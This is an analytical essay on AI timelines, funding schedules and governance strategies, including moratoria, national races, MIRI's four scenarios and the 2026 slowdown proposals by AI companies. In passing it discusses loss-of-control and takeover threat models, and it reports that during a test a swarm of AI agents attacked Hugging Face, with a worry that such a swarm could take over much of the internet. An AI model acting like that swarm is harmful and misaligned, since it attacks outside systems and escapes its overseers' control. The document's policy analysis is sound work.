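If the best schedule depends on when AGI will arrive, funders might also pay for better forecasts. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compares two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. If a funder who is nearly certain of the later forecast switches to the earlier one and changes its spending to match, its chance of success improves by about 40%, judged by its new beliefs. Switching in the other direction improves the chance by about 20%.

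A funder gains almost nothing from a new schedule if their confidence in one of the forecasts moves by less than ten percentage points, and very little if it moves from 40% to 60%. A funder who already gives both forecasts serious weight will have a schedule that works tolerably well for either, so more forecasting research is most useful to people who are very confident and might be wrong. Cook also argues that spending in 2022 was too slow even for the later forecast, so a funder could support an increase before settling the question of timelines.

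### A simpler model with lower spending

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety* reaches the same general conclusion with a simpler model. In the model, a group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. The time until AGI arrives and the amount of research needed could each be several times larger or smaller than the median estimate. If the donors haven't paid for enough research when AGI arrives, humanity dies out. Otherwise, they can spend any remaining money on other good things.

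If the median arrival date for AGI is a decade away, the donors should spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI still hasn't arrived. If the median is around 2050, spending peaks at 3% a year. If the median is a hundred years away, they should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year.

These rates are well below most of Cook and Corlouer's, partly because the donors value money left over after AGI. In an earlier version of the model, that money had no value, and the donors spent a much larger share each decade, in some cases all of it. How fast to spend therefore depends on both when AGI arrives and what money will be worth afterwards. The model can't represent a two-year timeline because the donors make only one decision per decade.

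In the comments, its author tried the same method with people instead of money. Suppose the field has 1% of the workers it is likely to need, recruiting increases the number by 20% a year, and the median estimate for AGI's arrival is 2050. Under these assumptions, everyone should recruit until 2050, and the field should start research only after that, using about 30% of each decade's labour. This is a more extreme version of Ord's advice, and it means nearly giving up on the half of cases in which AGI arrives before 2050. The author wasn't sure the method treated labour correctly, but the example shows how people who think their field is far too small can end up with a plan that works only if AGI arrives late.

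### Planning for a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues for planning for a wide range of dates because experts disagree with each other and many of them also give wide ranges themselves. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI early, thought AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was most likely to arrive in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would come by then and a 10% chance that it would come after 2050. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts much earlier, but the gap between them and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is still a good reason for outsiders to keep a wide range.

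Ord warns against using uncertainty about timelines as an excuse to pick a convenient date or to wait until the date is clear. In his interview with Wiblin, he compares the situation to a town near a volcano that might erupt within one year or after ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them.

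Ord's main example of slow work is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have people act on. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, and is still worth writing if, without that risk, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a quick project. Ord once worried that there was no time to write *The Precipice*, and now counts it among the best things he has done.

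This calculation is incomplete, as Ord recognises, because work that produces results soon may have more leverage while few people are doing it. Suppose that success counts for three times as much if AI arrives within five years, and that the quick project helps whenever AI arrives. The book then has to be 1.75 times as good as the quick project, or four times as good for someone who gives AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years. Ord replies that the best long-term projects can meet requirements like these. He tells Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value to the risk of arriving too late, but that this matters little if it would otherwise achieve ten or a hundred times as much as the alternatives.

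Such projects exist, but they are hard to identify in advance. Ord's examples include Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and AI governance, a field that Allan Dafoe was only starting to build ten years ago. Ord helped to found Giving What We Can in 2009, and it now has more than 10,000 members. Both projects succeeded and AI didn't arrive first, so they are evidence of how large the benefits can be but not of how often people get them. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

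Ord wants people to specialise in different timelines, so he thinks someone who can achieve something now should keep doing it. Someone with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a senior government post should usually take it, he thinks, even though AI may arrive first. People may choose the quick project because they dread spending years on work that AI suddenly makes obsolete. Ord replies that feeling like "a chump" afterwards doesn't make the original decision wrong.

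## Which strategies suit which combination of time, rivalry and difficulty?

Deciding whether to favour safety work means comparing it with alternatives, such as slowing AI down or helping a careful developer win, even when its benefits are known. Writers on AI strategy often make this comparison, but usually between plans for governments rather than projects for one funder. Few treat time and rivalry separately. The table sorts their recommendations into the four combinations of time and rivalry and shows what changes if alignment turns out to be very hard.

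| | If alignment is easy or moderately hard | Why | If alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long timeline, no race | Cooperate on safety research, standards and defences against misuse | Institutions have time to adapt and can adopt stricter measures later | Continue, but look for fundamentally new approaches |
| Long timeline, race | Negotiate limits on the race and build ways to check them | A bid for dominance would speed up rivals years before it could produce a lasting lead | Also prepare to halt development |
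| Short timeline, no race | Test the finished system and pause before deploying it | No rival can overtake the developer during the pause | Stop before building the dangerous system |
| Short timeline, race | Slow down by agreement, or secure a lead and spend part of it on safety | Ordinary regulation takes too long, and a careless rival might win | Halt development everywhere |

Writers say least about short timelines without a race, because they usually expect a short timeline to cause a race. The advice in that row comes mainly from Bostrom's models of a developer that can pause. The last row is the most disputed because its two recommendations conflict.

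### Cooperation, dominance or a moratorium

Most plans for governing advanced AI are versions of cooperative development, strategic advantage or a global moratorium.

Cooperative development lets several companies and countries keep building AI under shared rules. Governments require safety tests and support defences such as better cybersecurity and protection against engineered diseases. Since dangerous capabilities will eventually spread, the aim is to give responsible developers as long as possible to prepare before irresponsible ones catch up. This strategy adds the fewest risks of its own, because no single project has to succeed and governments can still switch to a stricter strategy.

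It also needs the most time. An attacker can use a new weapon as soon as it works, but defenders have to persuade a whole society to adopt the protection. With more than twenty years, cooperation is attractive even if alignment is hard, because researchers may find a safer way to build AI in the meantime. With only two or three years, regulators have little time to write rules and developers have strong reasons to break them.

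Strategic advantage means that one government, usually the American one in these proposals, takes control of its country's leading AI projects, tries to reach transformative AI first, and then uses its dominance to stop anyone else from building dangerous systems. The plan makes most sense if alignment is easy and the timeline is under five years. Rivals are then probably racing already, so hurrying adds less harm, and terrorists with powerful AI may be a bigger danger than misalignment. If alignment is moderately hard, the plan may also suit somewhat longer timelines, because a single project can apply its own safety standards without enforcing them on competitors. However, a government that starts twenty years early mostly provokes an arms race, which is hard to stop.

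Under a global moratorium, countries stop development above some level of capability, probably by limiting the computing power allowed for training. If alignment is very hard, this is the natural choice on any timeline under about ten years, because it doesn't matter who first builds a system that nobody can control. A moratorium may also be worthwhile on an extremely short timeline even if alignment is easy, because people could misuse an aligned system before society has prepared for it. But governments are less likely to agree to a moratorium than to either of the other plans, and chips may keep improving while it lasts, which would create an overhang.

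This reasoning gives the claim some support, because long timelines favour cooperative development, which leaves the most room for ordinary safety research and standards. Short timelines favour slowing AI down or helping one side win. But the comparison assumes that all three plans are feasible and that the difficulty of alignment is known.

### How sure must anyone be that alignment is easy?

Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and critics of matching strategies to conditions in this way object that even a modest chance of hard alignment favours a moratorium. An unnecessary delay does much less harm than a catastrophe, so the two mistakes shouldn't count equally. The invented scores below give the value of the future out of 100, allowing for both the risk of catastrophe and the harm from delay.

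| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | 98 | 20 |
| Moratorium that holds | 93 | 70 |
| Moratorium that fails | 80 | 15 |

A moratorium that holds is 5 points worse than cooperation if alignment is easy and 50 points better if it is hard. If it were certain to hold, a moratorium would be the better choice whenever the chance that alignment is hard was above about 9%, so even someone 85% confident that alignment is easy could prefer it.

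The usual objection to a moratorium is that it may fail, and that a failed one could be worse than none. If careful developers stop while a careless one continues in secret, the careful ones lose time they could have spent on defences. In this example, if there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard, attempting a moratorium is worthwhile only if it has at least a 72% chance of holding, but that threshold falls to 34% if the chance of hard alignment is 50%.

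The critics are right that a government shouldn't plan as if the most likely level of difficulty were certain. Whether that supports a moratorium depends on how likely one is to work and whether it would ever end. If a moratorium might permanently prevent beneficial AI, a score of 93 is much too high for the case in which alignment is easy.

A stronger objection to the strategic advantage plan is that its success is uncertain. The plan works only if alignment is manageable, the favoured government wins, and that government then uses its power well, since an aligned system may carry out bad intentions. If these have independent chances of 80%, 70% and 80%, the chance of all three is only about 45%. Supporters answer that the plan can still be the least bad choice if a race is unavoidable. Some also argue that almost any single government would be safer than giving thousands of people access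 to the same capabilities. That argument is plausible for biological weapons, but much weaker if the main danger is losing control of the AI, because centralising the project doesn't solve alignment.

### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, start from a pessimistic view of alignment. They belong to the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and think the necessary alignment research may take decades. They describe four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

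- Off Switch and Halt: countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects, and eventually use them to enforce a moratorium.
- US National Project: the American government races to build superintelligence and tries to control AI development worldwide.
- Light-Touch: companies continue much as they do now, with little government intervention.
- Threat of Sabotage: great powers keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

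They then rate the risk in each scenario. In the table, harmful lock-in means bad conditions that become permanent, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

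Off Switch and Halt is rated at least as highly as every alternative in every column, so this would still hold if alignment were easy and the first column no longer mattered. But the ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they leave out two disadvantages the pair list separately, the difficulty of bringing about a halt and the delay to AI's benefits. Those disadvantages are minor compared with extinction, but they could lead someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved to prefer another strategy.

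The US National Project also has a long list of things that must go right. As Barnett and Scher describe it, the project has to:

- keep its lead over other countries
- keep advanced AI away from terrorists
- avoid a war
- overcome any technical limits on progress
- avoid building a misaligned system
- turn its lead into lasting dominance
- prevent a seizure of power at home.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* interprets their report as showing that Off Switch and Halt depends on the fewest conditions. That counts in the strategy's favour, but one of its conditions, agreement among rival governments, may be harder to meet than several of the others combined.

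Barnett and Scher don't expect the other two scenarios to last. Light-Touch probably ends when AI becomes important enough to national security for governments to intervene, and before then foreign states may steal models that companies can't protect. Threat of Sabotage requires security weak enough for rival governments to see and damage one another's projects, but strong enough to keep terrorists out. The governments must also act before a rival gains a decisive advantage.

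Barnett and Scher see too little political will for a halt at present, so their main request is to build the off switch in advance, whether or not anyone ever uses it. Governments that think misalignment unlikely might still want it as protection against terrorism. MIRI's position is therefore useful on long timelines as well as short ones. Barnett and Scher think building an off switch would probably take months or more even if world leaders decided on it tomorrow, so a government that waits for proof of a short timeline may not have enough time left. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides draft treaty text for a postponement that might last decades, and a series of smaller steps towards it.

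### A slowdown, a halt or a lead

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended Plan A, a scenario less drastic than a halt, in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes Plan A as an arms-control deal that still advances research on aligning and controlling AI. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This could lengthen the period when AI systems can help with alignment research but cannot yet take over, which may be when extra time is most valuable.

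The plan's subtitle is "The least bad plan we currently know of", according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, which also lists four alternatives:

- Plan S: halt development indefinitely.
- Plan B: sabotage China's AI development.
- Plan C: spend some of the lead on safety.
- Plan D: race at full speed.

Plan A and a worldwide version of Plan S would need China's agreement, while Plan C needs only a lead and somebody willing to use it for safety work. With a very short lead, Plan C would hardly differ from Plan D. Rivalry therefore affects the choice of plan through how willing governments are to cooperate and how close the competitors are to each other.

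The choice between Plans A and S depends largely on how hard alignment is. The AI Futures Project says Plan S might even be better than Plan A. A commenter on the scenario thought alignment was much harder than the project does, and wanted a halt long enough to raise human intelligence so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. The reply was that raising the whole population's intelligence that much would almost certainly take more than thirty years.

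A halt that long might not last. A comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, apparently by the scenario's authors, puts the chance that the deal collapses or seriously weakens before 2040 at about 50%. If the yearly risk of collapse is constant, a deal with an even chance of lasting thirteen years has only about a 20% chance of lasting thirty. This is a good reason for a slowdown that devotes its time to alignment research from the start. But if alignment needs thirty years, a ten-year slowdown will fail however well it goes, and a 20% chance of a thirty-year halt may be the better bet.

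MIRI, the AI Futures Project and supporters of cooperative development all want stronger restrictions if alignment is hard and time is short. The greatest disagreement is over a government-led race for dominance. People who think alignment is manageable and a race is unavoidable can make a reasonable case for one, but Barnett and Scher call the US National Project reckless, and the AI Futures Project recommends a deal even though it expected superintelligence by 2030 without a deal. Part of this disagreement is about whether governments can change how much they compete, since a bid for dominance may itself create the race that its supporters use to justify it.

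The strategies also differ in how easily governments could change course. Moving from cooperative development to a moratorium mostly means tightening existing rules, while a government that has tried to dominate its rivals will struggle to win their trust. Barnett and Scher are a little more hopeful, because they think a halt could follow any of their other scenarios and that some of the work for a US National Project, such as preventing theft, would help to bring a halt about. If nobody knows how hard alignment is, being able to change plans easily later is a strong reason to start with cooperation.

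### The missing condition

The claim covers time and rivalry but not difficulty, which can change the ranking of strategies even when the other two stay the same. Suppose AI is thirty years away and nobody is racing. If alignment is easy, other people will probably solve it anyway, and extra money may do more good preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. If alignment is hard but solvable within thirty years, extra research could be the best use of the money. If it needs two hundred years, the money should probably go towards a long halt to AI development.

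Difficulty may also depend on the timeline. Forethought, like Carlsmith, thinks that current training methods may be unusually safe and that developers are more likely to have replaced them if the timeline is long. For example, a system that learned from scratch to win at a strategy game such as StarCraft would probably be much harder to align, though other new methods could turn out safer. The problem may therefore change during the extra years, and someone who assumes it will stay the same may overestimate how much a long timeline helps.

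### Fast work and slow work

Individuals and funders mostly can't choose between a treaty and a national project. They choose between jobs and grants, and for those it matters a great deal how long the work takes to have an effect. On a timeline of a few years, the most suitable options include:

- policy and governance work inside AI companies, where staff can influence decisions about the next system
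- detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that already exist, which Forethought thinks are most valuable on short timelines.

Other work takes longer to pay off, and some of it also becomes more relevant if AI arrives later:

- Outreach to school and university students, who need years of training before they can contribute much.
- Support for politicians in state or junior national offices, which can lead to more powerful ones.
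- Building up skills and seniority in one's own career, and recruiting more people to the field.
- Helping an AI safety field to develop in China. Forethought expects this to take a long time, and it thinks China's attitude to safety is more likely to matter on longer timelines.
- Policy work in China and in middle-sized powers, whose decisions will probably matter more if AI doesn't arrive in the next few years.

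American government policy matters on nearly any timeline, because the United States has most of the leading developers now and a good chance of keeping them. Timelines also affect which investments suit donors. Forethought notes that shares in today's leading AI companies are most valuable on short timelines, since on longer ones a slump could destroy their value or competitors could overtake the companies. A donor who buys these shares to pay for safety work later has to consider whether the investment also helps those companies race.

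Safety work and its alternatives both include fast and slow projects. Within safety work, a plan for applying existing safety techniques suits a two-year timeline, and a programme that trains future alignment researchers suits a twenty-year one. Among the alternatives, advising a company's board could change a decision next month, while a candidate for a state legislature might need fifteen years to reach an office with real influence over AI. A treaty to slow AI down is most urgent when time is short, but diplomats may need years to negotiate it.

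A short timeline is therefore a weak reason to abandon safety work altogether. An alignment researcher who becomes convinced that powerful AI is two years away could move from long-term theory to testing current systems, or to making an existing precaution easy enough for a hurried developer to use. The researcher has a better reason to leave the field if alignment also looks so hard that no work finished in two years would help. Working on a slowdown would then probably do more good, particularly if other people have already prepared the treaties and ways to verify compliance.

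## Can more time and less rivalry be brought about?

Anyone who thinks safety work is most valuable when there is plenty of time and no race could try to create those conditions instead of waiting for them. Work on slowing AI down then competes with safety research for the same people and money. Its value relative to research depends on how much delay one person can add and on what else a slowdown changes.

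### Research against delay

In 2022 the idea of deliberately slowing AI down was unpopular even among people who worried about AI. Katja Grace disputed that view in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, her essay for AI Impacts, and pointed out that societies had held back other technologies with large possible benefits, such as nuclear power and human cloning. Others in the field went further that year and argued that more people should work on buying time instead of doing technical research. A delay gives every alignment researcher more time, so someone who delays AI slightly may add more research than they could do themselves.

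A sceptic replied that buying time looks 100 times less efficient than doing more alignment research directly. The sceptic roughly estimated that 300 people were working on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable. Delaying AI by a year would therefore mean cancelling out a year's work by 30,000 people, to gain as much alignment research as 300 extra researcher-years would produce.

If there are 300 researchers in the field, someone who spends a year buying time instead of doing research must delay AI by 1/300 of a year, or about 29 hours, to contribute as much. If all they can do is offset the work of one AI developer out of 30,000, they delay it by about 18 minutes, a hundredth of what they need. One defender of buying time replied that the number of developers cancels out, because researchers and campaigners face the same opposition. The number of developers does cancel out of the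 29-hour target, but it can still affect how hard that target is to reach.

A law or an agreement slows thousands of developers at once, and one that covers a hundred times as many people doesn't take a hundred times as much work to win. The sceptic's argument is weak here because it assumes that people slow AI down by offsetting developers one at a time. Suppose a campaign takes 100 person-years and raises the chance of a one-year worldwide delay by ten percentage points. With 300 alignment researchers, the expected gain is 30 researcher-years, so the campaigners should have done research instead. With 3,000 researchers, the gain is 300 researcher-years and the campaign is better. A delay becomes more valuable as the field grows, while an extra researcher probably adds less.

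The calculation depends on two other assumptions. The first is that extra staff can replace a year of calendar time. If some research steps must follow one another, they can't, and the calculation undervalues delay. The second is that delay is harmless, but other dangers continue and people die in the meantime, as in Bostrom's models. Opposition could also make delay harder to achieve, since many people's livelihoods depend on AI progress, whereas most developers would gladly adopt a safety technique that had almost no downside for them.

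The numbers were guesses and are now out of date. In late 2026 Anthropic alone was moving more than 100 extra employees into safety, monitoring and related work, a third of the old estimate for the whole field, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a 2026 count of both groups, and a headcount is less informative now that AI systems do part of the work on both sides. The factor of 100 is a poor reason to ignore delay, but a campaign for delay still needs a realistic chance of slowing many developers at once.

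### The jump when a pause ends

A slowdown may lead to a risky burst of progress when it ends. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run triples every year. If governments ban larger runs for three years while chip factories keep working, developers will have 27 times as much computing power when the ban ends. They might then make three years of progress in a few months.

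This is the overhang objection. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that society would have no chance to learn from the weaker systems that would otherwise have come in between. Bostrom writes that, in an extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware, and then nobody can govern it.

Even in the example, the most powerful systems arrive no earlier than they would have without the ban, and researchers get three more years with the last system built before the ban. They lose time with the intermediate systems, which could be the most useful time. Regulators could avoid most of the jump by raising the limit in steps, but they would have to keep to those steps under pressure from companies with idle machines and years of lost revenue. Limiting chip production would reduce the overhang itself. Better algorithms are harder to hold back, because researchers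 can look for them in small experiments. For instance, when Anthropic put off its next large training run in November 2026, it continued smaller-scale research, which UA.News reports will make up for part of the delay.

Overhang is therefore a serious objection to a long ban that ends suddenly, but a much weaker one to a steady, slower pace.

### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

Most of the political argument is about China. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that whether they keep their advantage in computing power depends on their own choices. If a careful country slows down alone, a less careful one may build the first transformative system.

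Chinese models trail American ones by six or seven months, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't build on American work. They do this partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They also save money by using methods and training data that American companies have already paid to develop. An American slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less new work to build on.

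The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Each further step in capability requires multiplying computing power, so a large cut shortens the lead by less than one might expect. Sixteen is four doublings, so on these figures each doubling adds a little over three months. If American developers gave up half their computing power, this expected lead would fall to about ten months. If distillation continued to halve the gap, the actual lead would fall from about six and a half months to about five.

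Holding back finished models might reduce the American lead even less. If American companies wait six more months before each release, Chinese developers also wait six more months for new models to learn from. This helps only to the extent that Chinese developers' progress depends on copying American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%. If that lasts, delaying releases would deprive Chinese developers of little more, although the defences themselves should widen the American lead. ChinaTalk also notes that delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities.

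Ordinary safety rules would have an even smaller effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, while America has a tenfold advantage in computing power. It adds that most people who want a full pause want it to apply to China too.

The evidence for these estimates is thin, particularly on distillation, but they suggest that a slowdown of a few months would be unlikely to put China ahead. They don't support a five-year pause by the United States alone, which would last more than four times as long as even a 14-month lead.

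### Pausing before there is anything to study

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading developers did not pause. Dario Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense at the time because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Using them to study the risks, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria.

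Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this has changed. He calls current models an almost endless source of insight into how alignment succeeds and fails, and believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Researchers could still study existing models during a pause, so the objection that a pause would deprive them of systems to study applies only to models nobody has built yet. But next year's models will always be more informative than this year's about the ones that follow, so without a limit, the objection would justify postponing every pause until it was too late. Anyone who relies on it has to say when the danger outweighs what researchers would learn from a stronger model.

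By Amodei's rough estimate, AI models are already worth studying and will soon be too dangerous to improve at full speed. In July 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worries that within 6–12 months of his September essay, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet through hijacked computers.

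His judgement of 2023 is also based only on what researchers could have learned from experiments. Governments could have used a pause to start work on inspections and agreements, which don't depend on having capable models to study. More than three years later, there were still no such inspections or agreements.

### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom lists many other ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse:

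- A pause that comes too early looks pointless, and people refuse to pause again when it would help.
- Companies fill in forms that do nothing to reduce the danger.
- An exemption for national security pushes AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight and possibly less competent alignment research.
- Development moves underground or to less scrupulous developers and countries. Governments cheat on an agreement, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.
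- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value and intensifies competition between states.
- AI companies respond by playing down the risk and sidelining safety researchers, or some campaigners become violent.
- The pause causes a recession, leads to a repressive system of enforcement, or never ends.

He gives no probabilities, so the list can't show that pauses do more harm than good. He also says a failed campaign could have benefits, such as more money for safety research as an acceptable alternative.

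Some of these predictions can be compared with what happened later. Bostrom warns that if nobody heeds a call to pause and no catastrophe follows, the people who made it may lose credibility. Nobody heeded the 2023 letter and no catastrophe followed, yet by 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were themselves asking for a slower pace. Nor did they unite to deny the danger. The worry about empty paperwork looks better founded. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a reluctant company couldn't game.

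Most of the harms on the list come from a slowdown being badly designed or badly timed, so they are stronger reasons to plan how one would work before anyone needs it than reasons to avoid the subject.

### More time can bring more rivals

Longer timelines could increase rivalry. Suppose it costs $10 billion to reach a certain capability today, and better chips and algorithms cut the cost by two-thirds each year. After three years it would cost about $370 million, and after five about $41 million. Many more companies and governments could then afford to compete. China could also catch up with the United States in computing power. If the US advantage were sixteenfold and halved every two years, it would disappear in eight years.

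A short timeline with one clear leader may therefore leave more room for caution at the end than a long timeline with five equal competitors. In Armstrong's model, the leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead. But a short timeline can make rivals more desperate, and it gives governments less of the time they need to negotiate and to learn how to check what others are doing. Which effect is stronger depends partly on where the extra time comes from.

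A limit on speed and a limit on capability can add the same number of years but leave very different amounts of rivalry. If the leader alone slows down, it gains time by giving up its lead. If every developer moves at half speed, a seven-month lead becomes a fourteen-month lead, because the runner-up takes twice as long to cover the same distance. A fixed ceiling on capability shrinks the lead, since the leader waits at the ceiling while the others catch up, and the race could be closer than ever when the ceiling rises. Regulators could reduce this danger by letting each developer pass the ceiling only when it has good evidence that its own system is safe, which would reward the developer that is ahead on safety.

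### From the July letter to the November proposals

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might move faster than people could understand or control, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one. A comment published with the letter warned that a slowdown would work only if countries acted together, and that implementing it badly could make things worse.

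In his September essay, Amodei went further and asked the industry to slow down. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would seek an agreement with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he wants checkpoints instead of an open-ended pause, and limited exemptions from antitrust law so that competitors can cooperate on safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow its pace. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that policymakers' reactions were mixed.

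Governments acted later that month, but not to slow AI development. The United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures could help outsiders verify a slowdown, but the accord doesn't require one.

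In November the companies made more specific proposals. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that on the 22nd Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that no developer would cross until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On the 30th, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but asks for legislation. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

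The table gives the main measures, with details of Amodei's from Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

| Measure | Who would have to follow it | Time added | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the next large training run | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Under way |
| Wait before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable | Anthropic | 14 days per model | Announced as an experiment |
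| A similar wait, required by law | Frontier developers | 60–90 days at first, longer if an agency decides | Amodei's proposal |
| Block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has kept up | Frontier developers | Until safety improves | Amodei's proposal, with no values |
| Common limits based partly on perplexity | Developers that agree to them | Until monitoring reaches a milestone | Pachocki's proposal, with no values |

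The waiting periods directly address a deployment race inside the companies, because they delay the use of a new system to build the next one. The main complaint is that they are too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but the 14-day offer looks to him more like 85, and he thinks the driver should stop.

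Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of full self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. A voluntary wait of 14 days for each generation would add 12 weeks in total. A legal wait of 60–90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. But these are upper limits, because a company could keep improving its AI with older models during each wait. The voluntary wait is therefore far too short by Amodei's standard, while the legal one might be long enough if it applied to every generation.

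Zvi instead criticises Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause: that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Zvi is less worried than Amodei about authoritarian states getting there first, and finds that Amodei doesn't explain why AI can be built safely. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that bound everyone, including China. Zvi also thinks that, because developers have trade secrets to protect, they have only partly kept their promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

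### Who stands in the way?

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence at a summit in Shenzhen in November, though he also said that people had to be careful with it. He and Xi Jinping agreed that month that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims of the wider dialogue as preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents. Such contacts might make a later deal to slow down easier to negotiate and check, but neither government has promised one so far.

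Some of the resistance to slowing down is commercial. *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese edition of a UA.News article, reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Nvidia sells the equipment for building AI, so it would get fewer orders if companies built fewer new models. Critics also accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. Amodei says the rules he proposes should cover only frontier companies, but he would let a regulator decide which companies qualify, so nobody can yet tell whether the critics are right.

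Developers may also have a financial reason to want a joint slowdown. Each new generation of models is more expensive than the last, and slower spending would make it easier for investors to see how companies could make a profit. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its delay, although a broker recommended them and the company joined a major stock index on the same day. Companies are more likely to keep to a slowdown that suits them, but competition authorities then have more reason to suspect a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law that set the pace would remove that doubt and also bind companies that never volunteered.

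Legislation became somewhat more likely in November, when the Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections. One Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Even Amodei's more modest proposals might need that much support. Anthropic will decide in January whether to extend its six-week delay. It says it will extend it if its progress on safety isn't good enough. Its competitors have made no public promise to wait for it.
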